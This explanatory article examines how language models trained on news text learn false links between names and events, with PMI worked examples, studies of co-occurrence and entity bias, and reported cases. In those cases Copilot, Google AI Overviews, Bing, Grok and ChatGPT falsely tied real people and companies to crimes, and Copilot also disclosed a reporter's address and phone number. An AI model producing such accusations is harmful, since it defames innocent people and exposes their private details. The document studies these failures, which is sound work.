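# False associations between names and events in language models trained on news text

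## What a false association is and why news text produces it

In 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler of widows, because it had confused him with defendants whose trials he had covered. Simon Thorne, who lectures in computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explained in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's name had appeared for years on articles about abuse, violence and fraud, so the words of those cases became the most likely to go with his name. Thorne had to presume that the articles were in the training text, since Microsoft does not publish it. The mechanism is general and can produce false associations even if every article is accurate.

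A false association is a link that a language model learns between a name and an event or attribute, but that the facts do not support. Researchers also call such links "spurious". The names are those of people, organisations and places, which researchers call entities. The model learns these links from a news corpus, a large collection of news articles on which developers train it.

### Predicting the next word

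A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

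In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and compares its prediction at each position with the word that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Fine-tuning then trains the same model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as answering questions. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Jurafsky and Martin put a set of instructions for fine-tuning at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A witness in a provincial trial is unlikely to appear in those examples, so anything the model has learned about that person probably comes from pretraining.

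Training pushes a model to learn any regularity that lowers the penalty, whatever its origin. A model can learn from sentences about *A Room of One's Own* that Virginia Woolf wrote it. The same textbook points out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with men.

### Anna Keller and the word "fraud"

In an invented archive of 100,000 news articles, the name of a reporter, Anna Keller, appears in 500 articles, the word "fraud" in 2,000, and both in 300. Those 300 articles are examples of co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or names in the same text or passage. The two can be any number of words apart, as in the document-level definition in *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010).

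If name and word had nothing to do with each other, they would meet in 0.5 percent of 2 percent of the articles, which is 10. They meet 30 times as often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(Keller, fraud) = log₂ [0.003 / (0.005 × 0.02)] = log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits

A score of zero means that a pair appears together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences. In a small table of Wikipedia counts from the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, "cherry" and "pie" score 4.38 bits, and "information" and "data" score 0.09.

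PMI tends to be very high for rare words, a known weakness that the appendix also describes. A high value therefore means little without the underlying counts. If a witness's name appears in only one article in the archive, and that article mentions fraud, the name's PMI with "fraud" is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, which is higher than Keller's PMI from 300 articles. *Lexical Co-occurrence* compared PMI with other measures of document-level co-occurrence and found that it did poorly.

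Suppose a program must estimate, for each article with Keller's name, the probability that "fraud" appears in it. If it uses the rate for the whole archive, 2 percent, its average penalty is about 3.4 bits per article. If it uses the rate for her articles, 60 percent, the penalty drops to just under 1 bit. A language model predicts word by word, so the calculation for a real model would differ, but training likewise rewards it for expecting "fraud" near "Keller" because doing so lowers its penalty.

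But the PMI would be 4.9 bits whether Keller had reported, prosecuted, lost money in or committed the 300 frauds. Swapping the name and the word would also leave it unchanged, so it carries no information about who did what to whom.

### Together, related, or to blame

A model could learn from such an archive that Keller's name and the word "fraud" appear together. It could also learn a relation that the articles state: Keller reported on a fraud, someone else witnessed it, a third person prosecuted it. Or it could learn a causal claim, that a certain person's act brought the event about. A sentence can support one of these without supporting the others. "Keller reported in March that the fund held no assets, and police arrested its director in April" states that she reported. It doesn't state whether her report led to the arrest, and it gives no reason to think she emptied the fund.

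Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, test whether a model has learned a relation or only that certain words appear together. They compare the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" with its probability after "The capital city of France is not". The two probabilities differ greatly if the model has learned the relation, and are about equal if it has learned only the co-occurrence.

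Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria", each stated in ten different wordings. The models came to strongly prefer the right city over other cities, but adding "not" to the sentence hardly changed that city's probability. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 correctly answered every simple question about the facts, but only 58.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 38.8 percent of those that required two facts in a row. When the training passages instead conveyed the same facts indirectly, with several cities appearing equally often beside the country, the scores on those two harder types of question were 98.8 and 92.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain statements let a model rely on co-occurrence, which it learns more quickly than the relation.

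These results come from fine-tuning on small sets of made-up facts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may do better with common facts because they appear in many variations. That is somewhat reassuring for facts like Paris being the capital of France, but less so for facts about a local reporter, whose name may appear in hundreds of articles that never spell out what a reporter does.

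Ignoring the relation between a name and an event matters most when only the verb distinguishes one meaning from another. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) ask whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" ignores "born" and picks the place that appears most often with Obama's name, which is Chicago in their illustration. Such a model would probably give the same place for other relations too. By the same logic, it would name the same crime whether the prompt used "reported" or "committed". Elazar and colleagues accept some uses of co-occurrence. If the training text never mentioned Enrico Fermi's birthplace, guessing an Italian city from his name would be sensible, but guessing is a fault when the text contained the fact. For an accusation of crime, even an educated guess can do serious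 harm.

### Terms and scores

The links in Keller's archive have a confounder, which *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) defines as a variable that influences both the input and the output and so causes a spurious correlation between them. Here the confounder is a shared topic, the courts, which brings both Keller's name and the word "fraud" into an article. Suppose that 2,500 of the articles are court reports, including all 500 that name Keller, and that 1,500 of the court reports mention fraud. Within the court reports, we would expect 300 joint appearances by chance, which is exactly the number in the archive, so the PMI is zero. The topic therefore accounts for the whole surplus. A chatbot prompt that contains only her name doesn't restrict the topic in this way.

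A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer often enough in training for a model to learn it, even though the cue doesn't make the answer right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a surname ending in "kov", which often goes with a Russian birthplace but doesn't determine where a person was born.

Entity bias is a model's reliance on what it has learned about a name instead of on the text in front of it. When asked whether "founder" or "visitor" described the relation in the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 answered "founder". It answered "visitor" when Wang, Mo and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders that could stand for any of several founders and companies. This comparison is similar to a name-swapping test, which changes only the name in a text and measures how the model's output changes.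 Entity bias also limits the benefit of retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use in answering a user's question. A strong learned link may override a document that contradicts it.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Many hallucinations don't come from false associations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern that the model could have used to work out the answer. The paper also proves that pretraining leads to errors of this sort even when the training text contains none. A false association does give the model a pattern, so a wrong answer is more likely to be the same each time. An associated hallucination is a false answer that the model produces from a strong learned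 link to the person or thing in the question. A model can have a false association without producing such an answer if nobody asks about that person or thing.

Researchers who build detectors for such errors usually report one of two scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that the system finds. For example, if 80 articles should be flagged and a system flags 50, 40 of them correctly, its F1 is about 0.62.

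### What news writing contributes

A byline puts a name above a story about other people, with no verb to show how the name relates to the story. Readers know that the name is the writer's, but a model has to learn this from the name's position and newspaper conventions. When a reporter covers the same beat for years, their name also appears repeatedly with the same vocabulary.

heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that lawyers, judges and others whose work brings them close to defendants could be falsely linked to crimes, as Bernklau was. Crime reports name the victim, the lawyers and the judge within a few sentences of the accused. If the victim is a private person, their name may appear in no other articles, and it is then as strongly linked to the crime as the perpetrator's. Unlike a byline, though, these sentences state how the person is connected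 to the crime.

News outlets also publish copies of the same text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and many partners of copied articles were missing. Of 150 matched pairs labelled with help from an AI assistant, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches.

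Developers try to remove copies before training, but news text often still contains them. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 13.63 percent of the articles in RealNews, a set of 31 million from the web, still had a near-duplicate after its builders had filtered it. The figure for English Wikipedia was 0.39 percent.

If 40 papers carry the one article about the witness, the PMI of 5.6 bits hardly changes, because the counts for the name and for the name-event pair grow by the same factor. But the pair's count rises from 1 to 40, so the link looks well supported, and unless someone removes the copies, the model trains on the article 40 times. Local papers also cut agency stories, often heavily, according to *Newswire* (2024), a database of a century of American agency news. A cut version could easily keep a name and a charge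 but lose the clause that explained the connection.

Background paragraphs also repeat text within a single newspaper. A long trial produces dozens of follow-ups, and many repeat the same few sentences about the original crime and the people around it. A filter that compares whole articles will miss this repetition when the rest of each story is new. Lee and colleagues therefore also searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that recur word for word. Such passages made up 19.4 percent of RealNews, compared with 2.76 percent of Wikipedia, though the RealNews figure includes complete reprints as well as background paragraphs. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) describes the same problem in nineteenth-century American newspapers, where an advertisement that ran for months could lead a model to overestimate how strongly the words in it are associated.

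Finally, a newspaper page holds unrelated stories. On a scanned page, software has to find the borders between articles, captions and advertisements, and it sometimes gets them wrong. Web pages also combine unrelated stories. Nieman Lab's article on Bernklau has teasers for other stories below it, including one about the satirical paper The Onion buying Alex Jones' Infowars. A program that saved the whole page as one document would record a co-occurrence between Bernklau and Infowars.

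## Reported cases of people linked to crimes and events that were not theirs

Bernklau is one of several people and companies in Germany, the United States and Canada who have complained since 2023 that AI systems linked them to crimes or scandals that were not theirs. Copilot misstated Bernklau's role in the trials. Other systems attributed the actions of an associate, a stranger with a similar name or another company to the wrong person or company, and one interpreted slang literally. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits in which no court has yet decided what happened, so many details are still allegations.

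### A reporter described as the defendant

Bernklau had typed his name and home town, Tübingen, into Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. A translated transcript of a German television report, on the video platform alugha, includes some of the answers. One described a 54-year-old man of that name charged with abusing children. Another described a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken hostages. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentions a third, about an undertaker who exploited grieving women. The differing ages suggest that Copilot attached his name to different defendants and kept other details of each case.

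Bernklau then asked whether he really was a convicted father. Copilot answered yes and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It also gave his address, telephone number and directions.

According to heise online, Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned three days later. Microsoft referred reporters to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers, and Bernklau hired a lawyer. By September 22, 2024, Copilot's reply to a user in the United States explained the error and cleared him. Thorne, writing for Nieman Lab, describes this reply as an automatic response that Microsoft had built.

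### An informant with a life sentence

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court later convicted Hall. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* is based on Keene's memoir about this.

Jimmy Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, made false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) lists them and quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling of September 14, 2026. Three stated that Keene was serving life without parole. One of these attributed the sentence to "multiple convictions", another attributed it to the murder of three women, and the third placed him in Butner, North Carolina.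 The fourth overview stated that he had a conviction for drug trafficking. The overviews appeared in response to the searches "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", neither of which mentions a crime.

Hall is the obvious source of the murders, since Keene is known mainly for his part in that investigation. This is an inference, because the ruling doesn't link them to Hall. The mention of a specific prison town slightly supports this reading, because it looks more like a detail from text about a real prisoner than something the model made up.

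According to Keene, Google apologised after each of three complaints and blamed an error by its AI. In court, Google argued that a disclaimer described the Overviews as fallible starting points and that users could check the linked page. Durkin did not consider the disclaimer at this stage because the two sides disagree about whether one appeared. He wrote that many ordinary users would have no reason to question the Overview and check the linked page. He let the case proceed on the three statements about a life sentence.

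Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He alleges that the Butner statement reappeared on June 15, 2026, a year after his first complaints, and that later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". These later descriptions look like exaggerations of his own record rather than parts of Hall's. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October. Durkin treats Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The dates of his complaints matter because they bear on what Google knew when the statements appeared.

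### Basketball slang taken literally

In April 2024 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced a news story that falsely accused the NBA player Klay Thompson of vandalising houses. Grok based the story on talk of Thompson "throwing bricks", which is basketball slang for repeatedly missing shots badly. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson* gives only a thin account of the case. It is an incident database entry written by an AI system, and it records no concrete harm to Thompson.

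Grok named the right man but interpreted the fans' phrase literally. Thompson had thrown bricks in the basketball sense, which means he had missed shots. In ordinary news text, people who throw bricks are usually damaging something, so the training data probably contained far more examples of the literal meaning.

### Two people with similar names

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, displayed an AI summary that treated two men with similar names as one person. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran, businessman and adjunct professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of US citizens who, according to Knowing Machines, tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search himself and published the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*.

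Battle pointed out in his complaint, which the law firm BCLP quotes, that the summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. He asked for damages and the permanent removal of the false information. On October 23, 2024, a federal court in Maryland granted Microsoft's request to send the dispute to private arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold, so the public may never learn the outcome.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac may belong here too. He lost a concert planned for December 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia after people there complained about information in Google's AI Overviews. According to his statement of claim, the Overviews stated that he had a criminal record for internet luring and sexual assault, and that his name was on a register of sex offenders for a 20-year term (Unpublished, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*,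 2026). He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 but later ended the suit (Turtle Island News, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

MacIsaac's case is weaker evidence than Battle's that systems merge people with similar names. A shared name would explain the error, but the list of offences doesn't show who committed them, whereas the link in Bing's summary identified the other Battle.

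### Companies taken for other companies

Two related publishers in Munich, Verlagshaus24 and GeraMond, won a court order against Google on May 28, 2026. The dispute was over AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme. DeepLearning.AI's article *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the answer began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. The court found that nobody had accused the publishers of such misconduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies under suspicion.

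Some of the details fit other companies better than a publisher of books and magazines. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, one false claim was that the publishers sent invoices for company directory listings and "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls that never took place.

The search phrase also differs from Keene's because it already contained the accusation. Google's autocomplete had suggested the extra word, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. When a search phrase pairs a company's name with "fraud scheme", the model receives the two together before it processes any pages, and the search will tend to return pages about fraud.

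The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. They received an automatic reply referring them to an online form and used it, but a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. In court, Google argued that it was only aggregating other people's information. The judges disagreed and ordered it to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is preliminary, and Google planned to appeal.

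Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court returned the case to the Minnesota court where it began. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company says that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. The Overview might have confused Wolf River with another company, or there might have been no such lawsuit against anyone.

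### Inventions and overstatements

Some false accusations don't seem to come from another person's story. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge, Adams (2026), lists the statements, which include accusations of a shooting, several sexual assaults and the abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools also made up the sources they gave. According to Claims Journal (2026), he says that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, falsely linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer in 2023. Google does not contend that the 22 statements are true. Adams refused to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026, but at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are correct.

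False associations might still explain some of the 22 statements. Four of them connect Starbuck with the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which news articles often mention alongside conservative activists. The model could have learned the connection from such articles, although nobody has shown that it did. It is harder to see how co-occurrence could have produced the false claim that he has an ex-wife.

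Sergii Grybniak has sued Google and X because their systems' answers stated that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting the allegations. Accurate articles about the case can therefore mention fraud alongside his name, but the answers presented the accusation as a court's finding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* notes that people often sue newspapers over this sort of overstatement.

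### Learned links or retrieved pages

Thorne's explanation of the Bernklau case assumes that the link came from training. But Copilot, Bing's summaries and Google's AI Overviews can also retrieve web pages and use them to answer. A learned link can override the content of those pages, or the model may misread them, for example by attributing one man's criminal sentence to another man in the same article. A learned link could also make such a misreading more likely.

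Thorne did not test his explanation. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha, pointed out in the television report that Copilot combines search results from Bing with ChatGPT. Copilot could therefore have fetched Bernklau's own court reports when he typed his name. Soon after the story broke, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot about Bernklau and got an answer based on a broadcaster's report of the error. That report was almost certainly too new to be in the training text, so Copilot must have retrieved it.

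Perplexity, a rival system, gave The Decoder a similar answer from the same report, so retrieval alone might explain the corrected reply that Thorne attributed to a special fix by Microsoft. A learned link between Bernklau's name and crimes could still have caused the original error, because it could make a model more likely to misinterpret an article with his byline.

The sources that a system cites do not reliably show where a statement came from. The sources Copilot gave The Decoder for Bernklau included videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the German national anthem. In Keene's case, each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The statement may have come from training, but the model could also have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene while processing a page that reported it correctly. The Munich court found that some of the links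 between the publishers and other named companies appeared in none of the cited pages. They could have come from pages that Google's system retrieved but did not cite, from training or from a faulty combination of several pages.

Battle's case is the best evidence that an error came from combining pages. The summary linked to a page about the other man and described his crime. Volokh describes the error as merging two unrelated documents. But the model also had to treat "Jeffery" and "Jeffrey Leon" as names for the same person, and it could have learned during training to ignore such small differences.

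Some of these errors recurred. The accusations against Bernklau returned within days, three searches in Munich over three weeks gave similar answers, and Keene alleges that the Butner statement came back after a year. Random guessing, like DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday, is a poor explanation for errors this stable. But repetition doesn't show that a model learned a false link, because a web page that stays online can also keep producing the same error.

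Grok's story about Thompson may have needed both its training text and text it received later. If the posts were about a game that had just taken place, they could not have been in the training text, so Grok must have received them afterwards. It would have learned the literal meaning of "throwing bricks" earlier, during training.

A lawsuit by Mark Walters, an American radio host, involves an error that is easier to attribute to training. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a legal case involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It answered that the foundation had sued Walters for fraud and embezzlement, although he had never worked for the foundation and had no part in the case. Reason notes that the journalist had asked for a summary of a legal document and that ChatGPT said in some replies that it could not provide the information. If the model never had the document,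 it must have supplied Walters' name itself. Thorne suggests that it had learned a link between Walters and the foundation from text about gun rights. This is plausible, but the model could still have invented the embezzlement allegation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in Walters's suit in 2025, although Thorne writes that Walters won. According to ABA Journal, the judge held that no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's answer for fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice.

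An engineer at Google or Microsoft could separate the two causes fairly directly. They could ask the same version of the model the same question with retrieval switched off. If the accusation remained, training would be enough to produce it. They could also keep the retrieved pages and replace only the reporter's name with an unfamiliar one. If the model still attributed the defendant's crimes to the reporter, it would be misreading the page without relying on anything it had learned about Bernklau.

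Outsiders usually lack the record of which pages the system retrieved, and companies constantly change their models and search results. Researchers can sometimes trace an answer to its training text, but only when they have that text. A lawsuit could force a company to hand over such records. Adams expects discovery, the stage at which each side must give evidence to the other, to help resolve whether Starbuck's allegations are true. Few cases have come near that stage so far. Battle's went to arbitration, and MacIsaac ended his. The Munich court held Google responsible for the Overviews regardless of how the text arose.

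### No basis for a rate

By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine lawsuits in the United States over allegedly defamatory AI output, including Grybniak's two. That number depends on who learns of the error, can pay a lawyer and thinks a case is worth bringing. Bernklau found out because he looked himself up, and MacIsaac because he lost a concert. Someone who misses out on a job or a tenancy because of a false association may never learn why. Errors that do no damage also stay out of court. If a model credits a reporter with a rescue she only wrote about, the mistake is the same kind Copilot made about Bernklau, but she has little reason to sue.

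The broader figures in these disputes don't measure how often models falsely link people to crimes or events. The DeepLearning.AI article mentions an analysis that found inaccuracies in roughly 10 percent of Google's AI Overviews, but that figure covers inaccuracies of every kind. Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a number he got from Google's AI. Google replied that the number is unreliable because Starbuck himself argues that the AI routinely gets facts about him wrong.

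To estimate how often a chatbot falsely links people to crimes, a researcher would have to choose the names before seeing any answers. They could ask it the same question about every court reporter at a set of newspapers and count how many it falsely said had a criminal record.

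## What counts of names and words in training text show

Long before chatbots, researchers built programs to extract facts from news. One popular method, distant supervision, assumed that if a database lists a relation between two names, any sentence containing both names states that relation. For example, if the database lists a company and its founder, a program finds every sentence in a corpus that names both and labels it as saying that the person founded the company. A second program learns from these labelled sentences how people write about founding companies. The method needs no human labelling, but the assumption is often false, and researchers have counted how often.

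### Sentences that name a pair without relating it

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, matched Freebase, a large collaborative database, with New York Times articles. They read 100 matched sentences for each of three relations. For nationality, 38 percent of the sentences did not state the relation. The figure was 35 percent for place of birth and 20 percent for one place containing another, for an average of 31 percent. In Wikipedia, the three figures were 20, 20 and 10 percent.

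The gap exists because Wikipedia articles and news reports serve different purposes. A Wikipedia article about a person usually gives their citizenship. A news report names people alongside the country where something happened to them, but rarely adds that they are citizens of it, because readers care about the event.

A false match can also cause a program to make errors about other people. A database correctly records that Roger McNamee founded Elevation Partners, an investment firm, and a 2007 article accurately called him "a managing director at Elevation Partners". A program that takes the article's sentence to mean that he founded the firm may learn that managing directors are founders, and then wrongly name another firm's director as its founder.

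Riedel and colleagues replaced the assumption with a weaker one: if the database lists a relation between two entities, at least one sentence that names both might state it. Their model has a variable for the relation and a yes-or-no variable for whether each sentence states it. During training, the model gains a point if it marks at least one sentence about a related pair as a yes, and loses a point if it marks none. For an unrelated pair, it loses a point for every sentence it marks. It can therefore leave the managing-director sentence unmarked as long as it marks another, such as one saying that McNamee founded the firm. Of its 1,000 most confident findings, 91 percent were right, compared with 87 percent under the old assumption.

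A pair can also have several relations. Barack Obama was born in the United States and worked for it as president, but "Obama ran for the United States Senate in 2004" states neither fact. Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues use this example in *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (2012) to explain why their model lets each sentence state a different relation or none. They also checked over 2,000 matches in a second corpus, which mixed news, blogs, telephone transcripts and Wikipedia. The text did not state the relation given in the database in 36 percent of the matches for people and 39 percent of those for organisations.

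The New York Times dataset, which covers articles from 1987 to 2007, remained a standard test for years. For *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), Gao, Han and colleagues had four annotators read each of 9,744 sentences from the dataset's test portion, and found wrong labels for about 53 percent of the pairs. About 31 percent of the facts in the automatic labels were wrong, and the labels missed about two thirds of the facts that the annotators found. In an example of a missed fact from *H-FND* (2020), a sentence says that a woman called Manuela was born in Astoria, New York, but the dataset records no relation between her and New York. Gao and colleagues deliberately included 5,000 unlabelled sentences that a model had picked as likely to state a relation, so the 53 percent is not a rate for news text in general.

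That model was BERT, an early pretrained language model. It extracted facts better than older programs did, but it was also more prone to false positives, tending to report relations that were in the database but that no sentence in the data stated. Gao and colleagues suspected that BERT was relying on the names alone, which would be entity bias, and built a version with the names hidden.

All these checks start from pairs that really are related. They show that news text often names such a pair without stating the connection, but they don't measure how often a model would invent a connection for a pair like Anna Keller and "fraud", where the suspected relation is false.

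### Estimating an effect without retraining

The direct way to find out whether co-occurrence changes a language model's answers would be to alter the counts in its training text, train it again and compare. Elazar and colleagues considered this impractical for large pretrained models and looked for a way to estimate the effect from the counts and the answers alone. They tested three heuristics that a model might use to complete "Barack Obama was born in":

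- **Exact match.** The model repeats the ending of a sentence that it saw in training.
- **Pattern with object.** It picks the place that most often goes with the words "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- **Subject with object.** It picks the place that most often shares a sentence with Obama, whatever the wording asks for.

A plain comparison of counts with answers would mix up several causes. Two names that often appear together, for instance, probably also have their relation spelled out more often. Elazar and colleagues therefore drew a graph of what they believed influences what, from facts in the world through the training text to the model's answer. The graph determines which variables they must hold constant. The adjustment itself is a standard formula:

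P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

For the subject-with-object heuristic, X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that object as its answer. "do(X)" means that someone sets X from outside, as in an experiment. Z is the number of sentences that contain both names, sorted into five ranges from "at most 1" to "more than 1,000". The formula calculates the probability of the answer within each range, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common its range is.

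Elazar and colleagues matched each top-ranked object with the runner-up for the same subject and wording when their counts fell in the same range. For example, Safari, the web browser, shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so the main remaining difference is that Apple ranks first. The researchers also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", such as "Safari was sold to", which call for the same type of answer but probably a different one. A model that ignores the wording would still answer "Apple".

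They applied the method to 32 models that fill in blanks in sentences, all trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the effects for some of them in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern with object | Subject with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
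| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Thus, when an object appeared with the subject more often than any other object did, this made BERT-base about 18.5 points more likely to give it as the answer. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would have scored 0.23, so the effect isn't simply due to the most frequent object usually being the right answer. Untrained models with random settings scored close to zero, which shows that the effect comes from training.

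RoBERTa was trained on the same text as BERT but relied more on the wording and much less on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this may be because BERT and ALBERT, unlike RoBERTa, were also trained on a task about pairs of sentences. Since the same counts led to different behavior, the corpus alone is not enough to predict a model's errors.

The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the MultiBERTs, the subject-with-object effect was 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer, 57.6 for capitals and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for a person's place of birth and 0.01 for occupation. This matters for false accusations because two of the weakest effects concern people, while the strongest concern places and products. A weak effect doesn't prove that a model has understood the relation. Elazar and colleagues note that the model may have retained little about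 those facts or used some other heuristic.

The estimate depends on the graph being right. If a factor missing from the graph influences both the counts and the answers, the estimate is biased, and the bias can't be detected from the data. Elazar and colleagues describe checks for such hidden causes but leave them to later work.

### Wrong answers that are popular

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers six models gave to over 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and which city a basketball player was born in. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Ni and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia link to it, and co-occurrence by how many Wikipedia articles contain both names.

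In roughly 40 to 70 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject area, the entity it named was more popular than the right one. In 20 to 40 percent, the named entity appeared alongside the film, song or player in the question more often than the right one did. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names a film's producer instead of its director. Copilot made a similar mistake about Bernklau, whose name does belong with the topic, but in another role.

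Co-occurrence plays a smaller part in the other five models' errors. The wrong entity was more popular than the right one in 44 to 79 percent of their errors, but it co-occurred more often with the film or song in only 5 to 16 percent of errors on those subjects. For basketball players, that share rose to between 33 and 47 percent. Even the directors ChatGPT wrongly named were mostly obscure. The median one had 5 Wikipedia links and shared 2 articles with the film, compared with 21 links and 5 articles for the right director. ChatGPT answered 94 percent of the film questions correctly, so these errors were on the hard ones.

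Such shares are difficult to judge without knowing what chance would produce. A random director would almost never appear with a film in more articles than its real director does, so even 5 percent could indicate a learned link. But a random city might easily be more popular than a player's birthplace.

The basketball errors look like guesses at famous cities. The median wrong city had 186 Wikipedia links, compared with 75 for the right one, and ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities. A model can make this mistake without associating the player with the city. The co-occurrence counts are also tiny. A player and the true birthplace typically appear together in a single article, so a wrong city that appears with the player "more often" may do so in only two.

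Ni and colleagues also asked why a model learns some facts better than others that appear equally often. They define relation specificity as the number of articles that contain both the entity in the question and the right answer, divided by the popularity of that entity. Suppose two films each share 10 articles with their directors, but one film has 5 Wikipedia links and the other has 50. Their specificities are 2 and 0.2, because the director makes up a larger share of what is on Wikipedia about the less popular film. Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, the models answered those with higher specificity more accurately.

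The tests covered only true answers, but the finding may also apply to false links. A witness whose name appears in the news only because of one trial has a very specific link to the crime, while a politician whom newspapers mention alongside the same crime has thousands of other associations.

On questions about films and songs, all six models also gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that co-occurred more with the entity in the question. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after adjustment for popularity and were no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. For basketball questions, they were close to zero.

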